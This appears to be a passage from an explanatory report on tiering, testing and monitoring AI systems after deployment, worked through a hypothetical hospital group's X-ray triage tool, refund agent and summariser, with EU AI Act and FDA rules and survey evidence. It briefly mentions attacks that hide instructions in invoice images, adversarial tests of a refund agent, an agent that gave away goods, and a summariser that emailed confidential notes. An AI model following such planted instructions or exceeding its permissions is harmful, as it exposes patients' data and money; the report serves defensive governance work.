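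Averages across different kinds of harm are as misleading in test results as in risk scores. CAISI's 57% covered five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates were very different. If the agent's report gives one figure for all attacks, the group should ask for the figure for unauthorised refunds.

Organisations can also substitute paperwork for tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) separates controls, such as backup components and a way to hand over to a person, from tests, such as stress testing, red-teaming and deliberately causing faults. The hospital group may have a plan for what radiologists do when the triage tool crashes, but to find out whether it works, somebody has to switch the tool off at a quiet time and check whether the scans still reach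 the radiologists.

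## Revising tiers after deployment and judging whether the programme works

A test result applies only to the system and conditions tested, and both change after launch. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe an experiment in which Anthropic had an AI agent run a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes that a system's risk stays fairly stable after deployment, which is often untrue of agents. An organisation that never reviews its tiers makes the same assumption.

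### Events that should reopen a tier or a test

A system's tier depends on how much harm it could do, so a change in the software, inputs or attackers can affect its test results without changing its tier. If the hospital group buys a new scanner, the X-ray triage tool needs new tests, but it stays in Tier 4 because a missed collapsed lung is as dangerous as before.

| Event | Example at the hospital group | What to redo |
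|---|---|---|
| New use or user group | Nurses start using the summariser for ward handovers | The tier, then the robustness claim and the tests |
| Changed model or supplier | The CV tool's vendor switches to another language model | All the tests, and the tier if the new model can do more |
| Drift in the data | The share of scans from portable machines doubles | Tests under the conditions that have become common |
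| New tools or permissions | The customer-service agent can open patients' accounts | The tier, then the claim and the attack tests |
| Incident | The summariser emails confidential notes to the wrong people | The severity score, and tests of that failure |
| New kind of attack | Security researchers hide instructions in pictures of invoices | Attack tests of every system that reads such files |

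The supplier may change the model without announcing it. The contract should require notice, but the group can also ask the agent the same 200 billing questions every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. If many answers change at once, somebody should ask the supplier what it did.

Regular reviews catch other changes that are too gradual to count as events. A tool that ten people tried in January may have 3,000 users by December, although nobody decided to expand it. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes a software platform for AI governance in which a system's tier determines how often it needs fresh evidence, and attack tests run both on a schedule and after particular events. The hospital group might review Tier 4 systems every quarter, Tier 3 systems twice a year and the rest annually.

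### Setting an alarm threshold

Drift has no clear starting date, so staff need a number they can use to decide when to act. For the X-ray tool, the most direct one is the count of collapsed lungs it failed to mark as urgent. Radiologists read every scan anyway, so an analyst can compare the tool's ranking with their reports. The interviews in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* suggest that such comparisons are fairly common because they are simple. Ten of the participants did no monitoring at the time, mostly because their projects were at an early stage.

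The group sees about 100 collapsed lungs a quarter. If the tool still misses 5% of them, it will miss five in an average quarter and more in some quarters by chance. The binomial distribution gives the consequences of each possible threshold:

| Misses that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter | Chance of an alarm in a quarter if the miss rate has doubled to 10% |
|---|---|---|
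| 8 | 12.8% | 79% |
| 9 | 6.3% | 68% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 11 | 1.1% | 42% |

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a false alarm costs €10,000 in staff time, and a doubled miss rate delays five more patients a quarter, at a cost of €50,000 each. Suppose also that the group estimates a 2% chance in any quarter that the miss rate has doubled. If an alarm prevents one quarter's extra harm, lowering the threshold from ten to nine adds about €340 a quarter in false alarms and avoids about €650 in harm. Lowering it to eight adds about €640 more and avoids only another €570, so the group should choose nine. For a low-tier tool, where a miss does less harm, the same calculation gives a higher threshold.

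The tool may no longer meet its claim even if the alarm has not gone off. If the miss rate rose to 8%, just above the 7% that the claim allows, the count would reach nine in only about 41% of quarters. Portable scanners are even harder to monitor because they account for only about ten collapsed lungs a quarter, so the tool could miss three of them without changing the total much.

Changes in the tool's outputs give an earlier warning, because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. Suppose the tool normally marks about 14 of 140 scans a day as urgent. If the group investigates whenever the number is 3 or lower, or 25 or higher, chance alone will cause about one investigation a year. If a new scanner made the tool mark a quarter of all scans as urgent, that would almost certainly trigger an investigation on the first day. A flu outbreak could also trigger one, so the group would need to look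 at the scans to find out whether the tool is at fault.

These calculations assume that results vary only by chance, but performance in hospitals also varies for other reasons. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a COVID-19 model that scored a randomly chosen sick patient above a healthy one about 70% of the time. Over 19 weeks of use, this figure ranged from 66% to 74%. An alarm set at 68% would have gone off even though the model's overall performance stayed at its usual level. The group should therefore use the shadow-mode trial to measure normal variation before it sets a threshold.

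Some failures are serious enough to require action before the count reaches nine. A single refund above €100 would mean that the payment system's limit had failed, so staff should stop the agent immediately. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends tracking the success rate of attacks on systems in use. This rate is useful for comparing months, but it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

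Staff also need to know in advance how to respond to an alarm. If the X-ray tool reaches nine misses, radiologists could stop using its ranking that day and read the scans in the order they arrived. An analyst would check that the misses were real and sort them by scanner, hospital and software version. If seven of the nine came from one new scanner, the tool could return to work on the other machines while the vendor fixed the problem. The tool would have to pass the tests for that scanner again, and someone outside the radiology department would approve the restart.

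### What the law requires after a change

In the EU, a high-risk system also needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The AI Act defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Because robustness is one of the requirements, an update that made the X-ray tool less reliable on portable scans could qualify even if it improved the tool's average performance. Providers of systems that keep learning can avoid a new assessment for changes that they defined in advance and documented.

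Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan. Much of the data has to come from users such as the hospital group, so the purchase contract should settle who counts the misses and how the vendor gets the counts. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template. That deadline is three months before the high-risk rules apply to the CV-screening tool.

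Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadlines run from two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The limit for a death is ten days. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

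Medical devices have their own reporting rules for deaths and injuries, so for them Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If the X-ray tool contributed to a patient's death, its vendor would report this under the device rules, whereas the CV tool's vendor would report discrimination against disabled applicants under Article 73. That report would normally go to a national authority, but it would go to the Commission's AI Office if the vendor had also developed the general-purpose model behind the tool.

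The starting date of Articles 72 and 73 is unclear. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but set no new date for these articles, and Digital Policy Alert lists both as applying to regulated products since 2 August 2026. However, both cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that put systems in that category do not apply yet. The exemption for systems already on the market also depends on the postponed dates. The later dates therefore seem the better reading, although a vendor would lose little by setting up its monitoring early.

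In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change. But if the FDA approves a "predetermined change control plan" when it first reviews the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

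For example, the vendor of the X-ray tool might plan to retrain it for each new scanner model. The plan could require a detection rate of at least 93% on 910 new images of collapsed lungs, and describe what would happen to patients if the retrained tool did worse. Teaching the tool to find broken ribs would be outside the plan and need a new application. The vendor thus commits to a test before it knows the result. The FDA reviews the method in advance but not each later result, so the value of this arrangement depends on how demanding the test is.

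The American scheme covers only medical devices and Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, so neither would apply to the refund agent. The hospital group could still borrow the idea by agreeing with the agent's vendor on a list of changes and a test the vendor must pass before making each one.

### When the refund agent gains access to accounts

Suppose the billing department wants the agent to read patients' accounts so that it can explain an invoice without asking for the details. The agent would then see invoices that name treatments, such as an HIV test or a stay in a psychiatric ward. The model and the refund function would stay the same, and the department might regard the change as a small convenience.

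The group therefore scores the agent again before granting access:

| Factor | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 4 | A leaked diagnosis could cost somebody a job or expose them to violence |
| People | 5 | 5 | The same patients use the agent |
| Reversibility | 2 | 5 | The group can correct a refund but cannot take back a disclosure |
| Autonomy | 5 | 5 | The agent still answers without approval |
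| Exposure | 5 | 5 | Strangers can still send it text |
| Dependence | 3 | 3 | Staff can still answer by phone |

Severity of 4 puts the agent in Tier 3, and four other scores of 4 or 5 raise it to Tier 4.

The existing evidence hardly helps, because the agent's claim covers only unauthorised refunds. The €100 limit caps the money a thief can take but does not protect a diagnosis. The group needs a second claim, that at most 1% of attackers will obtain any information from another person's account. Under the group's rules, supporting that claim would require 299 adaptive attackers to try and fail. At €400 each for half a day, they would cost €119,600, excluding the trial and the outside audit.

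This burden might persuade the billing department to request a narrower use. The account system could give the agent only the logged-in patient's amounts and due dates. The agent would have no permission to read treatments or other people's accounts, whatever instructions the language model followed. Once a tester had confirmed this, the group could score the narrower use, which would bring severity back to 3 and keep the agent in Tier 3. The agent could no longer explain what a charge was for, so some patients would have to phone.

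If the group granted full access and the agent leaked a diagnosis, Article 73 would still not apply, but EU data protection law would. That law generally requires an organisation to notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, so the group should add the agent to its data breach plan before granting the new permission.

### What surveys show about practice

Early studies found that few organisations protected their AI systems from attack. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. All 28 said that AI security was important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. The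 researchers chose organisations that already used machine learning seriously, so companies in general were probably even less prepared.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They recruited largely through direct messages, so there is no meaningful response rate. Although 17.3% reported that somebody had got around one of their AI systems or workflows, only five people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. In one of these cases, job seekers submitted spam to improve their chances, and the hospital group's CV tool might face similar spam.

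The survey also suggests that organisations put more effort where they saw more risk, even without a formal system of tiers. Those that had experienced such an incident, thought an attack likely or had more mature AI projects had more protective measures in place. Organisation size made no significant difference. But Grosse and colleagues counted kinds of measures, including documentation, and did not assess how well the measures worked. Organisations with better monitoring may also simply notice more attacks.

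More recent surveys show that written policies are now common but testing is still uncommon. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) surveyed 113 heads of security. Two-thirds had a separate AI policy, but 71% had never tested their AI systems with attacks, and 37% said such testing was not currently a priority. While 60% kept a register of approved tools, only 23% periodically checked their inventory. Even if every organisation that checks its inventory has a register, more than 60% of the registers get no regular check. A tool that gained new permissions could therefore keep its old tier for years.

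A World Economic Forum survey looks more encouraging. SC Media's *Security risk assessments for AI tools nearly double* reports that 64% of business leaders said their organisations assessed the security of their AI tools, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Both surveys could be right, because an assessment may be a questionnaire that a vendor fills in, while an adversarial test requires somebody to attack the system. The answers also depend on who responds. In a 2026 survey by the security training company SANS, half of the leaders reported a formal AI risk programme, and leaders and practitioners disagreed more about governance than about anything else.

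The figures for hospitals are somewhat better. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that 70.7% of the hospitals using machine learning in 2024 had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, up from 62.6% a year earlier. Only 58.1% evaluated or monitored their models after introducing them. The share that tested their models under changed conditions may well be lower, because checking accuracy on ordinary patients does not test robustness.

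Organisations that clearly assign responsibility for AI seem to have better practices. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) rated about 500 organisations on a four-level scale, based on their answers to questions. Those with clearly assigned responsibility averaged up to 2.6, while those without a clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. Only about a third reached level three in their controls on agents. McKinsey sells advice on this subject and the answers are self-reported, so the comparison does not show that assigning responsibility causes the higher scores.

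Frontier developers also have weak internal checks, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of 12 developers on how they govern risk, and the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

Many large companies publish nothing about AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that 32 of the top 100 did not acknowledge any AI risk. They estimate that the same is true of 62% of the top 1,000, plus or minus eight percentage points. They invited companies to correct errors or send missing documents, and 16 of the 173 that received the email replied. A company can manage a risk without writing about it, so these figures do not measure how many companies do nothing.

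Companies' disclosures only partly reflect the risks they face. Saeri and colleagues found that companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it. But while 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged the risk of discrimination, only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

All these surveys count policies, tests or public statements, but they do not show whether an organisation tested its riskiest systems more than the rest.

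There are also few reliable figures on cost. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These were forecasts for an early draft, and they look low for any system that needs skilled testers. In the hospital group's Tier 3 test, the 59 attackers alone cost €23,600. Kroll's *AI Innovation Surges as Security Fundamentals Lag* reports that organisations spend an average of 13% of their AI budgets on testing, but this includes using AI to test other security controls, so it is a poor guide to the cost of complying with a law.

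### Whether putting effort where the risk is reduces harm

The studies above provide no direct evidence that tiering makes AI systems safer. None measured harm before and after an organisation introduced tiers. Nor did any run the experiment that would be most convincing, which would give some organisations a tiered testing programme, have others spread the same budget evenly, and compare the harm a few years later.

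Records of past incidents can't settle the question either. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 publicly reported AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings. Internal monitoring probably detects a larger share of all incidents, because those that a company catches and fixes quietly rarely reach a public database.

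Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. The comparison is somewhat circular because they judged compliance partly by how each incident was discovered. It also does not show that monitoring made the incidents less harmful.

Workplace safety offers much stronger evidence. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) picked some workplaces to inspect at random from a list of those with many injuries, so researchers could compare them with similar workplaces that it had not picked. In a 2023 paper, the economists Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel made this comparison and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries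 by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have worked almost as well.

This supports putting effort where the risk is, and suggests that ranking by the size of the risk can be good enough when every inspection costs about the same. The hospital group's four fixes differ widely in price and in how much loss they remove, which is why fixing the largest risk first worked so badly with a budget of €200,000. OSHA also had years of injury records for thousands of workplaces, while the group has a handful of important systems and very few serious incidents.

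Two other results suggest that rules can change outcomes, but they are less relevant because neither compares targeted effort with effort spread evenly. Saeri and colleagues cite a finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European competitors, once they had to report them. Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, cite a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities from Windows XP to Windows Vista after the company introduced a secure development process, and a 91% fall between two versions of its database software. The Microsoft figures have no comparison group.

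### Measures of success and failure

Without outside evidence, the hospital group has to find out whether its own programme works. It could track a few measures and decide in advance which results would be a warning:

| Measure | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of the year's harm that comes from Tier 1 and Tier 2 systems | More than a quarter |
| Age of the evidence for Tier 4 systems | More than a year, or older than the current version |
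| Time from a triggering event to a finished review | The change goes live before the review is finished |
| Share of incidents that staff find before outsiders do | Less than half |
| Exceptions that have passed their end date | Any in Tier 4 |

The first measure should use the amount of harm instead of the number of incidents. Suppose the group has 30 incidents in a year. The 24 in the lower two tiers cause €2,000 of harm each, and the other six cause €100,000 each. The lower tiers then cause only 7% of the total harm, as they should in a good tiering system, even though their 80% share of incidents looks like a failure. If one of those 24 incidents had instead caused €400,000 of harm, the lower tiers' share would have been 43%, and the group should find out why the tool involved scored so low.

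A small share can also mean that nobody looks for failures in the lower tiers. The group could borrow OSHA's method and choose some low-tier systems at random for a thorough test. Random choice matters because the owners of neglected systems are unlikely to volunteer them. If the group has 40 low-tier systems, tests 20 and finds no serious fault, it can be 95% confident that fewer than five of the 40 have one, provided the test would have revealed it.

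The inventory should record the tested version next to the test date, because recent results may not apply to the version in use. If the vendor last tested the X-ray tool nine months ago and has updated it twice since, the date looks acceptable, but the results are for a version that none of the hospitals still runs.

The group can also compare its forecast for each fix with the result. It paid €60,000 for a filter that was supposed to halve the 80 fraudulent refunds a year. If 70 still get through, the filter seems to have prevented only ten, worth €30,000. But if twice as many people attacked the agent that year, there might have been 160 without the filter, so it would have stopped 56% of them. The group has to record attempted attacks as well as losses to distinguish a weak filter from a good one in a year with more attacks.
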